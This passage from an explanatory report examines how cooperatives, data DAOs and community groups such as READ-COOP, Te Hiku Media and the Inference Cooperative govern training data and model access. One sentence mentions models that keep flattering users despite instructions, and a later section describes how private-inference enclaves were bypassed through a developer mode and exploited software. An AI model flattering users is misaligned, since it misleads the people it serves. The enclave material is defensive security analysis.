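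The majority was 99.4 percent, but only about 15 percent of all tokens were used to vote, and the published result doesn't show how many people voted. The vote was also off-chain, so the blockchain doesn't carry out the decision automatically, and members generally have to trust a core team to do it, as Han, Lee and Li explain in *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025). As with the choirs' licence, revoking this one later wouldn't undo training that Flower had already done.

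### COLLECTIVE-1 and the ChatGPT collective

Flower wanted the data for COLLECTIVE-1, which Vana announced on March 26, 2025 as "the world's first decentralized, user-owned foundation model". Vana's co-founder, Anna Kazlauskas, said it had seven billion weights and used private data from more than a million users, in a post that Raymond reproduces in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*. The whole network had roughly a million people at the time. Kazlauskas's figure can't be a count of people who had agreed to this use, because the Reddit collective did not vote on its licence until four weeks after the announcement.

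WIRED reported on April 30 that the two companies had trained the model, partly on private messages from Reddit, X and Telegram. The model probably exists, but neither company seems to have released its weights or test scores, or said how many people's data went into it. Flower's chief scientific officer, Nic Lane, had predicted that a user-owned model would "outperform existing alternatives". None of the 30 blog posts Vana published between the announcement and mid-October 2026 has COLLECTIVE-1 in its title.

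In its announcement, Vana promised users "direct ownership" of the AI they helped create, without giving them a particular share or vote. The Reddit collective described the model in its proposal as open-source. That would make ownership worth less, because contributors couldn't refuse uses they dislike or count on a fee for each use.

A collective for ChatGPT histories followed in July 2025. Members upload their ChatGPT export, which includes the feedback they gave on answers and details such as their subscription level. They receive tokens based on the amount and quality of their data, and can vote on who may use the pool and which new tools to fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT Data Collective launches to give users control* (2025). They can delete their data at any time. These histories would be excellent material for personal models, but the collective's purpose was to pool them.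 It does not seem to have published its membership numbers or any vote results. Vana's current list of apps includes the Reddit collective but not this one.

Vana has since changed direction. An earlier press release, Vana Foundation's *VDataDAO Launches, Turning Instagram Posts Into a Shared Dataset*, described Vana as "the blockchain for user-owned data". By October 2026 Vana was telling people who write about it to say "data portability" instead of "user-owned". Under the system it completed that September, a person lets an app read particular data for a set time and can withdraw permission at any point. The app may get only an answer, such as how long someone slept last week, without the underlying records. This is close to the rule that Hardjono and Pentland proposed for credit unions, and it gives each of Vana's 1.5 million users finer control over their own data. But the new system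 gives users no vote on how a company trains the model that reads their data.

### How five holders can outvote 5,000 contributors

In most DAOs, a few holders have most of the votes. Han and colleagues report that the three largest addresses held an average of 67 percent of the tokens across 179 major DAOs. They also cite research in which 24 percent of token holders voted in a typical off-chain ballot, and about 11 percent in on-chain ballots, where voting costs a fee. True turnout may be somewhat higher, because one person can own several addresses and vote from only one. Zihayat and Bagheri (2026) studied 266 DAOs and found that everyday work was concentrated too, with a small group of contributors completing most of the tasks.

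Suppose a political consultancy wants to buy the private messages in the Reddit collective's pool. The 21,000 contributors hold equal shares of 20 million tokens, about 952 each, and all of them oppose the sale. Five investors who never uploaded anything each hold a million of the other 10 million tokens, and they support it. If 24 percent of the contributors vote, those 5,040 people cast 4.8 million votes against the sale, and the investors win with 5 million votes for it.

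| Voting rule | Votes of the 5 investors | Votes of the 5,040 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 5,000,000 | 4,800,000 |
| Quadratic voting | 5,000 | about 155,500 |
| Quadratic voting, if each investor splits their tokens among 1,000 addresses | about 158,100 | about 155,500 |
| One person, one vote | 5 | 5,040 |

With 211 more voters, the contributors would have won under the ordinary rule. But if three investors had 67 percent of the tokens, as in the average DAO, the contributors would lose even if they all voted.

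Quadratic voting is an attempt to fix this. The price of votes rises with the square of their number, so 10 votes cost 100 tokens and 1,000 votes cost a million. The Reddit collective approved such a system in April 2025, to begin only after at least half of the circulating tokens had moved to Vana's blockchain. Under rDataDAO's *Activate vRDAT Voting System on Vana Chain Post RDAT Migration*, members would lock up their ordinary tokens and receive voting tokens that they could not transfer. This offers little of the protection the proposal claims against people who pose as many voters, because an investor can spread ordinary tokens over a thousand addresses before locking them up. The collective would have to check that each voter is a different person, and if it can do that, it could give each person one vote instead.

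Concentrated voting power also seems to harm the organisations themselves. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026), a study of 570 DAOs, found that weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower when voting power was one standard deviation more concentrated. Growth was slowest where the largest holder had a medium-sized share, big enough to swing votes cheaply but too small to bear most of the damage. Growth here mainly means the value of assets that users deposit, so the figure is weak evidence about data collectives. But the conflict of interest could easily be worse in a data collective. An investor in a financial DAO loses some money when the platform suffers, whereas the five investors have no messages in the pool and lose no privacy by selling it.

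### The First International Data Union

The First International Data Union (FIDU) is a newer attempt to organise people around what they tell chatbots. According to Curzon Price's *Data unions*, a 2026 article for the British innovation foundation Nesta, FIDU began after OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in 2025, and it aims to keep this information under members' control and manage it according to their values. The article does not give FIDU's legal form, number of members or voting rule, or mention anything it has built or negotiated.

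FIDU is closer in purpose to personal models than Vana's collectives are, because it aims to keep members' conversations rather than license them out. But OpenAI would still have its own copy, so FIDU could fully control a conversation only if the member had it through a service FIDU runs, or got the chatbot company to delete its record afterwards. Anyone considering joining would need to know who would own the stored conversations and whether a majority could vote to license them.

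Curzon Price supports data unions but expects them to struggle as they grow. Negotiating for millions of people is expensive, and if too few members take an interest, the union's aims may diverge from its members' aims. Power could also corrupt the people who run it. Curzon Price compares this risk to what happened at OpenAI, where the non-profit foundation struggled to keep control of the for-profit arm.

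### Whether tokens solve the funding problem

Data unions also have what Nesta calls a "cold start" problem. A pool of data is worth little until many people have joined, and people have little reason to join until it is worth something. Meanwhile the organisation has to pay for software, lawyers and computers. An ordinary cooperative struggles to raise this money because its members can't contribute much, and outside investors are reluctant to put in large sums for a single vote or none.

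Supporters say tokens can solve this problem because the collective can pay its first members with a stake in its future, and investors can buy the same stake for cash. Variant, an investment firm that backs crypto projects, argues that tokens let people earn from the value of the models trained on their data, instead of selling the data once for a fixed sum. The 2025 review by Han and colleagues also describes a theoretical model of personal data sharing in which users gain more from a platform governed by token holders than from a centralised one.

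The Reddit collective's record supports part of this case, since tokens attracted contributors and its 21,000 uploads exceeded its target of 20,000. Tokens can also raise money quickly. According to the unsigned *Tokenomics* draft, ORA sold 500 million tokens in a different model in five minutes, for about half a million dollars. But Vana also had conventional venture capital from Paradigm, so its progress does not show that tokens can pay for everything.

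There is much less evidence that contributors have earned anything. Zerion valued all 30 million of the Reddit collective's tokens at about $13,080, far less than the $60 million Google agreed to pay Reddit. At that price, the average contributor's 952 tokens were worth about 42 cents. The listing is probably for the older tokens that members were supposed to exchange when the collective moved to Vana's blockchain, so the newer ones may be worth more.

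Each token carries a vote, so even a successful token sale moves votes from contributors to investors, a drawback that supporters tend to leave out. A collective could avoid this by giving every verified contributor one vote and selling investors non-voting shares of its income. Investors would pay less for these shares, because contributors could turn down a profitable sale of their messages.

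## Organisations that own the models they train: Transkribus and Te Hiku Media

READ-COOP, a European cooperative based in Innsbruck, also sells shares to raise money, but it limits how many votes anyone can buy. It runs Transkribus, an online service that turns images of historical handwriting into text. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition from recordings that its community gave it. Both organisations train and run their own models, so they can decide what goes into a model, who may use it and when to switch it off. The Reddit collective's members could only vote on whether another company might train one. At READ-COOP and Te Hiku, individual members and contributors have much less say than the organisations do.

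### Training a model on one writer's hand

Transkribus comes close to offering personal models, because a user can train a model on one person's handwriting. The user is often a historian and the writer has usually been dead for a long time, but the user still has to ask who owns the model and whether they can use it outside Transkribus.

Suppose Eva has photographed 2,000 pages of letters by an eighteenth-century midwife. She uploads the images and transcribes some of the pages as accurately as she can. Transkribus' *Data Preparation* recommends starting with 5,000 to 15,000 words, or about 25 to 75 pages. If Eva transcribes 60 pages, the software trains a model on 54 of them and sets aside six to check the model's progress.

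She can train from scratch or start from a base model that already reads similar handwriting, which usually reduces the number of pages she has to transcribe. According to Transkribus' *Model Setup and Training*, the software goes through the training pages up to 100 times by default and stops early if the results on the six test pages no longer improve. It measures results by the character error rate, the percentage of characters the model gets wrong. The average for handwriting on Transkribus is about 5 percent, which would leave Eva with about 75 mistakes to correct on a page of 1,500 characters. The model may make more mistakes on her other pages, because the software uses the same six pages to decide when to stop and to report the score.

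Eva's subscription may let her read the letters with one of READ-COOP's most powerful models, called "Super Models", such as Text Titan, but she can't use one as a base for a model adapted to the midwife's handwriting. Transkribus says this is because of the amount of data in these models. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of Text Titan that READ-COOP was training on more than 400,000 pages in 17 languages. READ-COOP uses its users' transcriptions to improve its models, so users may contribute to a model that they can't build on.

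### Who owns Eva's model

The model is private unless Eva shares it. She can share it with the people working on a particular collection, or publish it to all Transkribus users with or without her training pages. She can later withdraw it. Under READ-COOP's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), other users may run it only inside Transkribus.

By October 2024, the platform had 230 shared models, many of them made by users. *The cooperative governance of artificial intelligence* (2025) analyses Transkribus models as a cultural commons, a resource that a community looks after together. This describes reasonably well how users help one another, but READ-COOP controls all access to the models because it hosts them and does not publish their weights.

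Under the terms, Eva clearly keeps her images, transcripts and training data, but the terms don't settle who owns the model. She could claim it under their broad definition of user content, which includes anything a user generates through the service. READ-COOP could reply that the ownership clause lists only the images, transcripts and training data, and that READ-COOP keeps every right it hasn't expressly granted. One member complained in a 2023 survey that "you don't own the model data".

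Eva can't take the model out of Transkribus, whoever owns it. READ-COOP's earlier *General Terms and Conditions*, in force from January 2024, allowed users to export the files of models they had trained. READ-COOP removed that right from the terms that took effect on November 8, 2024. *Upcoming Changes to Our Terms and Conditions* (2024), its summary of the main changes for users, did not mention the removal.

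Thibault Clérice, who reviewed Terras and colleagues' article and helps develop the rival platform eScriptorium, criticised the silent change. To his knowledge, READ-COOP had never built the export function, so users may not have lost a working feature, but they did lose a written promise they could have asked READ-COOP to keep. The same revision removed a promise of two months' notice before READ-COOP shut Transkribus down. The current terms let it end the service without promising any notice.

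Eva can still export her images and transcripts in open formats and train a new model elsewhere. By October 2024, 22 of the 102 datasets on HTR-United, a public catalogue of training data for text recognition, came from Transkribus. She would lose any Transkribus base model she had started from, so she might need to transcribe more pages. She should export everything before closing her account, because READ-COOP may then delete her content and doesn't have to release her training data unless it contains personal data.

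After Eva deletes her pages, READ-COOP may keep copies of any material that isn't personal data and use them to improve its services. It may also charge for a guarantee of complete deletion. Terras and colleagues explain that READ-COOP ensures that training inputs can't be traced to specific documents, partly for legal reasons. This also makes it hard for Eva to find out which models were trained on the midwife's letters.

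Institutions can also pay READ-COOP to install Transkribus on their own servers, which keeps their documents in-house. This gives them more privacy, but they don't own the model, because they use the software under READ-COOP's licence.

### Votes, money and decisions at READ-COOP

READ-COOP started with a working service and existing users, thanks to public money. The European Commission put €10.6 million into the research projects that produced Transkribus, and by 2019 the service had 20,000 registered users. The grants ended that June, and the researchers founded the cooperative on July 1 to keep the service running.

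A private individual joins by buying one share for €250 and paying €62.50 a year, and gets one vote. An institution pays €250 a year and gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes for 20 shares. It can buy more shares to support the cooperative, but they carry no votes. Five institutions with a million euros of shares each would have 25 votes between them, the same as 25 individuals with €6,250 of shares in total. Members can sell shares back to the cooperative but can't speculate on them, because shares in an Austrian cooperative change hands only at their nominal value. READ-COOP instead rewards its largest shareholders with privileged access to its computing infrastructure. This is a better way to attract investors than the Reddit collective's tokens, because it doesn't take votes away from everyone else.

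But few users are members. Terras reports in *Cooperative AI in the Archive* that by October 2025 READ-COOP had 261 members in 36 countries and more than 400,000 registered users. That is about one member for every 1,500 accounts, although a member institution may have many users. Eva can't attend members' meetings or vote unless she joins.

READ-COOP gets most of its money from subscriptions, from credits that users spend to process pages, and from large transcription contracts, rather than from members' fees. It reinvests its profits. At the 2024 rates, its 227 members at the time would have paid about €38,000 a year in fees, probably not enough to employ one engineer. The cooperative had 36 staff, equivalent to about 21 full-time jobs. Terras and colleagues do not give its turnover, but they report that staff costs had reached 85 percent of it before the cooperative reduced its workforce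 slightly in early 2024.

According to READ-COOP's founding announcement, the general meeting of members has the final say. Members vote on the statutes, policies and finances, while the board runs the business. In 2025, 75 of 255 members (29 percent) took part in the annual meeting, in person or by proxy. This was down from 62 percent in 2020, when there were 55 members, but still high for a cooperative. In May 2025, the founding chair and the managing director finished their terms. Annemieke Romein became chair, and Florian Stauder and Michaela Prien became co-executive directors.

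Members have influenced the product, but evidence that they reversed a decision is harder to find. They helped redesign the logo, and they test mock-ups of new features before the programmers build them. READ-COOP added a subscription for teams after users asked for one. Andy Stauder, then the managing director, said the cooperative had collected members' feedback on new prices and on replacing the desktop program with a website, and "took to heart" what they told it. Terras and colleagues do not identify a price members lowered or a plan they stopped.

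Prices would be a good test of members' power because they are a common complaint. Transkribus began charging for general use in October 2020, after giving new users 500 free credits. In January 2024 it switched to 100 free credits a month, and it now gives 50. Eight of the 34 members who answered the 2023 survey named cost as a disadvantage of membership. Only three said they joined to influence the cooperative's direction, and seven said they joined for the discount. Most respondents felt engaged, but more than half had joined in the first 18 months, so they were probably keener than the average member.

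Clérice argued that READ-COOP treats users' data much as OpenAI does, because it trains on the data, sells access to the improved models and keeps the weights private. Terras and colleagues, nearly all of whom were board members or members of the cooperative, replied that any user can join, attend meetings and vote on how the cooperative uses the technology. They also pointed out that no shareholder can take a profit, and that every co-owner would have to agree to a sale of the business. These are real differences from OpenAI. Members who wanted to restore the right to export models, for example, could press for a vote, which OpenAI's customers cannot do.

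Terras and colleagues' main reason for keeping the models closed is that larger AI companies could copy them and undercut the cooperative. That is a good reason not to publish the weights, but a weaker one for refusing Eva a copy of her own model. READ-COOP could let her run it elsewhere under a licence that forbids her to pass it on. Some users would break the licence, and members could decide whether to accept that risk.

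### Te Hiku's recordings and guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster. It began in 1990 and built a large archive of te reo Māori, the Māori language, including recordings of native speakers. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow, so Te Hiku decided to train a speech recogniser. It first recorded elders, whose speech was closest to that in the archive, but it needed far more examples than they could provide.

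Te Hiku Media then asked the public to read phrases aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That averages about seven minutes per person. Because Te Hiku already had the text of each phrase, nobody had to transcribe the recordings before training. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that Te Hiku used the recordings to build the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori, with open-source software called DeepSpeech.

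Te Hiku later switched to tools from NVIDIA, which reports 92 percent accuracy for the model. If that is the share of words it transcribes correctly, the model gets about one in 12 wrong. NVIDIA has an interest in a good result, and accuracy on clear modern speech may not carry over to old radio recordings. RNZ's published conditions for a project using archive recordings include checks on how well the tools handle dialects and names that are no longer in use.

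The contributors gave their recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian, or *kaitiaki*, looks after the data for the people it came from and must follow *tikanga*, Māori customs and values, when deciding how to use it. For recordings made in Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, Te Hiku is the guardian. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* allows the organisation to use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit those values and help to revive, preserve and promote the language.

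Organisations that use Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription tool, keep more control than Transkribus users do. They remain the guardians of the audio they submit and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its speech service, whereas Transkribus users have to let READ-COOP use their content for improvements.

The licence depends heavily on the guardian's judgment. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about the broadcaster, describes Māori self-determination as a way of life informed by tikanga, "not as a system of rules or legal clauses". Relying on judgment allows Te Hiku to refuse a harmful use that nobody foresaw when writing the licence. But a contributor who disagrees with Te Hiku has no vote under the licence and may find it hard to prove a breach. She depends on the five iwi to hold Te Hiku to account.

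Te Hiku has refused to sell te reo recordings to outside companies, including Lionbridge, an American supplier of training data. The conditions for the archive project also forbid anyone to rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports that the guardianship licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships.

Te Hiku now offers its models through Papa Reo, a platform that other organisations' software can connect to. Outside users send audio and get text back without receiving the model weights, so Te Hiku can cut off anyone who breaks the licence. It also wants Papa Reo to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The New Zealand government is funding the project for seven years from 2020. After that, Te Hiku will need another source of money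 that accepts its licence.

### OpenAI's Whisper

Te Hiku could withhold its own recordings from technology companies, but they could still collect te reo Māori audio from the web. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of web audio. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its ten-day campaign.

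Te Hiku staff objected to Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, in Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Willison quotes their main questions: where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from that data and release it to everyone. Their complaint was about consent as well as payment. People had put te reo on the web for many purposes, and OpenAI had not asked Māori whether training a speech model should be one of them.

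Te Hiku also tested whether Whisper could be useful. Its staff fine-tuned the model for te reo Māori and New Zealand English and greatly reduced its errors, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of their post. They still decided not to use it in their services because of how OpenAI had obtained the data and because they feared it would harm Indigenous languages. Te Hiku could refuse because it already had a working recogniser, and a group with no model of its own would have found that much harder.

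On Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that OpenAI consult Māori about their data and release new versions of Whisper trained without the language. Someone replied that the request was on the page for an English-only version and directed mmitchell to the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI had agreed, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

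Te Hiku's refusal therefore did not stop an outside company from building a model that handles te reo, though it may have made that model worse. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites a *Time* magazine report that Te Hiku's recogniser was more accurate than similar attempts by large international technology companies. Te Hiku could lose that lead as those companies find more recordings or learn to train on fewer.

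### Scarce data, engineers and a useful product

READ-COOP and Te Hiku both started with data that was hard to get elsewhere. Researchers in the Transkribus project estimated in 2019 that recreating its training data would cost €2–3 million. The Reddit collective was in a weaker position, because Reddit could sell its users' public posts to Google without asking the collective.

Both organisations also had people who could train a model on the data. READ-COOP grew out of a university research project and now employs its own engineers. About 11 people were working on Te Hiku's data science project in 2024. The Reddit collective relied on Flower for this, and the UK choirs relied on IRCAM and the artists. A group that can't train a model has to give someone else access to its data before it gets anything useful, and then depends on a licence to control what happens next.

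Finally, the people who contributed had a use for the result. Transkribus users correct pages because they want to read the documents, and their corrections also serve as training data. Te Hiku needed transcripts of its own archive, and its listeners wanted technology that understood their language. The Reddit collective had to pay contributors in tokens, since a Reddit language model would have been of little use to most of them.

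Public funding made much of this possible. The New Zealand government awarded Papa Reo NZ$13 million. Transkribus had €10.6 million behind it, far more than most data cooperatives could raise, and Terras and colleagues accept that READ-COOP is an outlier for this reason.

Scarcity is the least secure of these advantages. General-purpose language models have become better at reading old handwriting, and Terras and colleagues acknowledge that these models threaten Transkribus's position. If the models become good enough, READ-COOP's data will matter less, and the cooperative will have to keep its users through its tools, support and the say it gives its members.

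## The Inference Cooperative: members governing access to models made by others

The Inference Cooperative trains no models, so it does not need the scarce data and specialist engineers that READ-COOP and Te Hiku depend on. It buys inference on open-weight models from several companies and offers it to members through a chat website and an API that members' own software can connect to. Members vote on which models to offer, who runs them and what membership costs.

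Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, started the Inference Cooperative in late September 2026. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, Schneider (2026) writes that he chose inference because its cost rises in proportion to use. A cooperative can so start small, without the capital that training a model requires. With help from an AI agent, he built a basic imitation of ChatGPT from open-source software within a day or two.

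The Inference Cooperative's dues start at $5 a month, and many members pay $15. Every member gets a vote and the same $15 monthly usage credit, however much they pay. Members who need more can buy extra credit, which doesn't expire.

### From the founder's control to members' votes

Schneider's first charter gave him all the power, but required this to change once there were 50 members. Membership reached 50 in about a month. Members then agreed to a second charter, which lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss Schneider as general manager. In November he wrote that they had not yet dismissed him.

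A good way to start a cooperative is to set a fixed trigger for handing control from the founders to the members, because somebody has to make quick decisions at first and founders easily find reasons to keep making them. The founders of Holly+ still had most of the control eight months after its launch.

In one recorded vote, on November 25, the cooperative's members approved the remit of a group that looks for better computing suppliers. According to the Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*, members must approve any change to the computing infrastructure. If they don't agree on any of the group's proposals, the group goes dormant until there is demand for it. The vote was on a procedure that nobody seems to have opposed, so it doesn't show whether members could prevail over the manager.

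The Inference Cooperative is legally a project of Metagov, not a cooperative. Metagov, a non-profit research network on online governance that Schneider co-leads, is its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor normally receives the money and signs the contracts for a project with no legal existence of its own. This saves a small group the cost of setting up an organisation, and American non-profit law stops insiders from selling the project and keeping the proceeds. But members depend on Metagov to honour the charter. If they dismissed Schneider and Metagov refused to accept the dismissal, they would probably have a weaker legal case than READ-COOP's members, who belong to a registered cooperative with its own statutes.

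The Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* describes four AI agents that help to run the service. The most powerful, Inferencebot, monitors the servers, handles memberships and holds the master key to the gateway, the software that passes members' requests to suppliers. It takes instructions only from the general manager and one other account. Members can question another agent in a chat room, but that agent can't change anything. A vote to dismiss the manager would therefore achieve little until somebody else controlled the servers and Inferencebot, so members would be wise to arrange for a second keyholder before they have a dispute.

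### What a vote can change

| Matter | What members can decide | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Which models to offer, and which one a new chat starts with | Somebody has to host the model |
| Suppliers | Which companies run the models | Each supplier sets its own terms |
| Default instructions | What the chat website tells a model before each conversation | The model may not follow them, and API users write their own |
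| Privacy | Whether chats go to an encrypted service by default | No current supplier is best on both privacy and energy |
| Price | Dues and the size of the credit | What suppliers charge |
| Base model's training | Nothing | The developer decides |

The Inference Cooperative's *Models* lists three suppliers. Tinfoil runs models inside encrypted enclaves, which keep it from reading prompts, but it doesn't disclose where its electricity comes from. GreenPT and Regolo run on renewable energy in the EU, but members have to trust their privacy policies. Regolo promises not to store prompts.

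Members can choose a model and supplier for each conversation, so most decisions don't need a majority. A member who cares most about privacy can use Tinfoil for its encryption, while another can use GreenPT for its renewable energy. A vote matters more for the default, because many people never change it. New chats start with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, on GreenPT. Tinfoil offers the same model, so the cooperative has in effect put renewable energy ahead of encryption for people who keep the default, though members could reverse that choice.

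Open weights also give members some protection against losing a model the way GPT-4o's users did. If DeepSeek stopped offering one of its models, other companies could keep running it. But members have no influence over how DeepSeek trains the next one. If they dislike its answers about Chinese politics, for example, they can only write an instruction or switch to another model.

### How an enclave hides a prompt from its operator

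Privacy promises are hard to check. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore reported the results of planting fake secrets in prompts to AI suppliers and watching for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many suppliers, dropped three of them in response, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also stopped classifying 125 endpoints, or connections to particular models, as retaining no data, though for some this was only a precaution. None of this is evidence against GreenPT or Regolo in particular, but their members' prompts are also protected by a written promise.

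An enclave replaces part of that promise with hardware. It is a sealed-off part of a server whose memory the processor encrypts, so even an administrator with full control of the server sees scrambled data. Tinfoil (2025) compares it to a locked safe that the operator can move or power but can't open, because only the code inside has the keys.

Suppose Dele, a member, wants help with a letter to his employer about an illness. He needs to know that the enclave is real and that the program inside won't copy his prompt. His software checks both through a process called attestation.

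1. Tinfoil publishes its code. An automated system builds the program and records its fingerprint in a public log. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the program, and it changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor measures the program it has loaded and signs a report of the result. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, such as AMD.
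3. Dele's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the public log. If they don't match, it refuses to send the prompt.
4. If they match, his software encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can read it. The model writes its reply inside the enclave, which encrypts the reply before sending it back.

The check also covers the model's weights, according to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*. Tinfoil can't secretly replace the model with a smaller one to save money, because the fingerprint would change. ChatGPT's customers have no similar way to check which model they are using.

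Tinfoil can still see which model a customer uses, when, and how long the prompts and replies are. It doesn't moderate API requests, so the encryption that protects Dele also makes misuse harder to catch.

The cooperative itself might also be able to read Dele's letter. It tells members that with an enclave "even we can't read your prompts or responses", but this is true only if encryption starts on Dele's own device and his software checks the enclave. The cooperative's gateway sits between members and suppliers, and Tinfoil warns that an enclave doesn't protect text that a customer gives to a proxy before the verified connection begins. If the cooperative's server handled the encryption and the check for him, whoever controlled the server could read the letter first. A web search also sends the query outside the enclave.

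Enclaves can also fail in less obvious ways. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes failures at two other suppliers. Phala, apparently one of the three that OpenRouter dropped, had left a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code by exploiting a flaw in software inside the enclave. A company that makes an app for NEAR AI had reviewed that software, which was public, and noticed as early as August that some of the controls had no password, but it missed the two other weaknesses that the attacker used.

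Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to check that program for mistakes. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software on which Phala and NEAR AI built their services. Few individuals would pay for such an audit to protect their own chats, so auditing is a good job for a cooperative. According to Schneider, some of the Inference Cooperative's members are cybersecurity experts, who could check a supplier for the other members.

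### Bargaining with $750 a month

Fifty members paying $15 a month bring in $750, and each can spend $15 in credit. If they all used their full credit and the cooperative had to pay suppliers the same amount, it would have nothing left for its servers. If they all paid the $5 minimum, it would collect $250 and could still owe $750. The cooperative therefore needs some members to use less than they pay for, and it already expects to change its prices as usage grows.

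A supplier has little reason to change its terms for a customer of this size. OpenRouter had far more influence over Phala. It sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after November 11. The cooperative's strength is that it can switch suppliers easily, since other companies can run the same open-weight models.

Universities could form a much larger buyer. In June 2026 Schneider proposed an inference cooperative for American academic institutions, and discussions are continuing. His own university's deal with OpenAI was worth about $2 million, which is what more than 11,000 people would pay in a year at $15 a month. But if the universities were the members, they would probably hold the votes, and the students and staff using the service might have no more say than they do under a contract with OpenAI.

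A larger membership could also keep a model running after every supplier had dropped it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the cooperative offers, can run on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. If renting one cost $2 an hour, running the model day and night would cost about $1,460 a month, or the dues of 98 members paying $15 each. Those dues would leave nothing for other models, and the largest models need several GPUs. Still, a few hundred people could afford to preserve a model they cared about if its weights were open.

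### From choosing a model to changing its behaviour

Members could influence the models' behaviour most easily by voting on default instructions. They might decide, for example, that the assistant should admit uncertainty about medical questions and avoid flattery. The manager could add those two instructions to the chat website the same day, and they would apply to every model. But a model with a strong tendency to flatter may still flatter users despite the instruction, especially in a long conversation.

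Fine-tuning can change such tendencies more thoroughly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to test whether the public could write the principles used in fine-tuning. Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a constitution, a list of written principles. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then trains on the revised versions. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and further training rewards the kind of answer that fits them better.

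For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults voted on possible principles in Polis, the tool that the UK choirs later used, and could add their own. In total, there were more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across different groups of voters, and rewrote them as a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people.

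The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

The results suggest that a group can vote on principles for training without making the model less useful. But after the vote, the researchers, not the participants, decided which statements to keep and how to word them, and Anthropic decided whether to use the results. In March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

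OpenAI has also asked for the public's views. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes their intended behaviour. It adopted some of the changes participants favoured and rejected others. Like the choristers, participants in both companies' projects could influence the result but had no right to have their preferences adopted.

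The Inference Cooperative's members could make the result of a similar exercise binding, because their charter lets them adopt policies that the manager has to follow. They would vote on principles, train an adapter for an open-weight model, and offer the result alongside the existing models. A supplier that sells access to standard models may not agree to load a customer's adapter, so the cooperative might have to rent its own machine. Tinfoil lets customers run their own programs in its enclaves, but 50 people would again have trouble covering the cost.

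Attestation could then help members enforce their vote. The cooperative could publish the adapted model's weights and the fingerprint of the version members approved. Each member's software would connect only to that version, so a manager couldn't quietly alter the model after the vote. Members of READ-COOP and the Reddit collective have no comparable way to check that a model matches what they decided.

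Members who disagreed about the principles could use different versions. Some might want an assistant that challenges their political opinions, while others might want one that avoids politics. Adapters are small enough for the cooperative to store both, so members would mainly have to agree on how many versions they could afford to run.

### The Public AI Inference Utility

Schneider also advised the founders of the Public AI Inference Utility, which gives people access to models that public institutions have built. The best known is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Metagov announced that people outside Switzerland could use Apertus through the Utility, and the Inference Cooperative offers it too.

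Schneider calls the Utility a consumer cooperative. But the entry for the *Public AI Inference Utility* in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects with a public purpose, describes it as a non-profit project under Metagov and compares its aim to "a BBC for AI". The comparison is apt because the BBC has public duties but its viewers don't vote on programmes. The Utility also depends on organisations that provide computing. In *Become an Inference Partner*, Public AI invites them to supply computing power for a pilot and offers them weekly office hours and shared chat channels with its team.

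The Utility does not seem to give users a vote on how the Swiss institutions train Apertus, and it couldn't guarantee one, because it only serves the model. Swiss citizens have some indirect influence because their government funds the institutions, but a user in Kenya has none. She can make her own version, because the developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. That right is valuable to someone with engineers and computers, but not to most people who only want to chat.

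Website owners had more influence over Apertus's training than its users did. The developers left out pages from sites whose owners had disallowed AI companies' crawlers, including pages copied before the owner objected.

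## What a group gains by withholding or withdrawing training data

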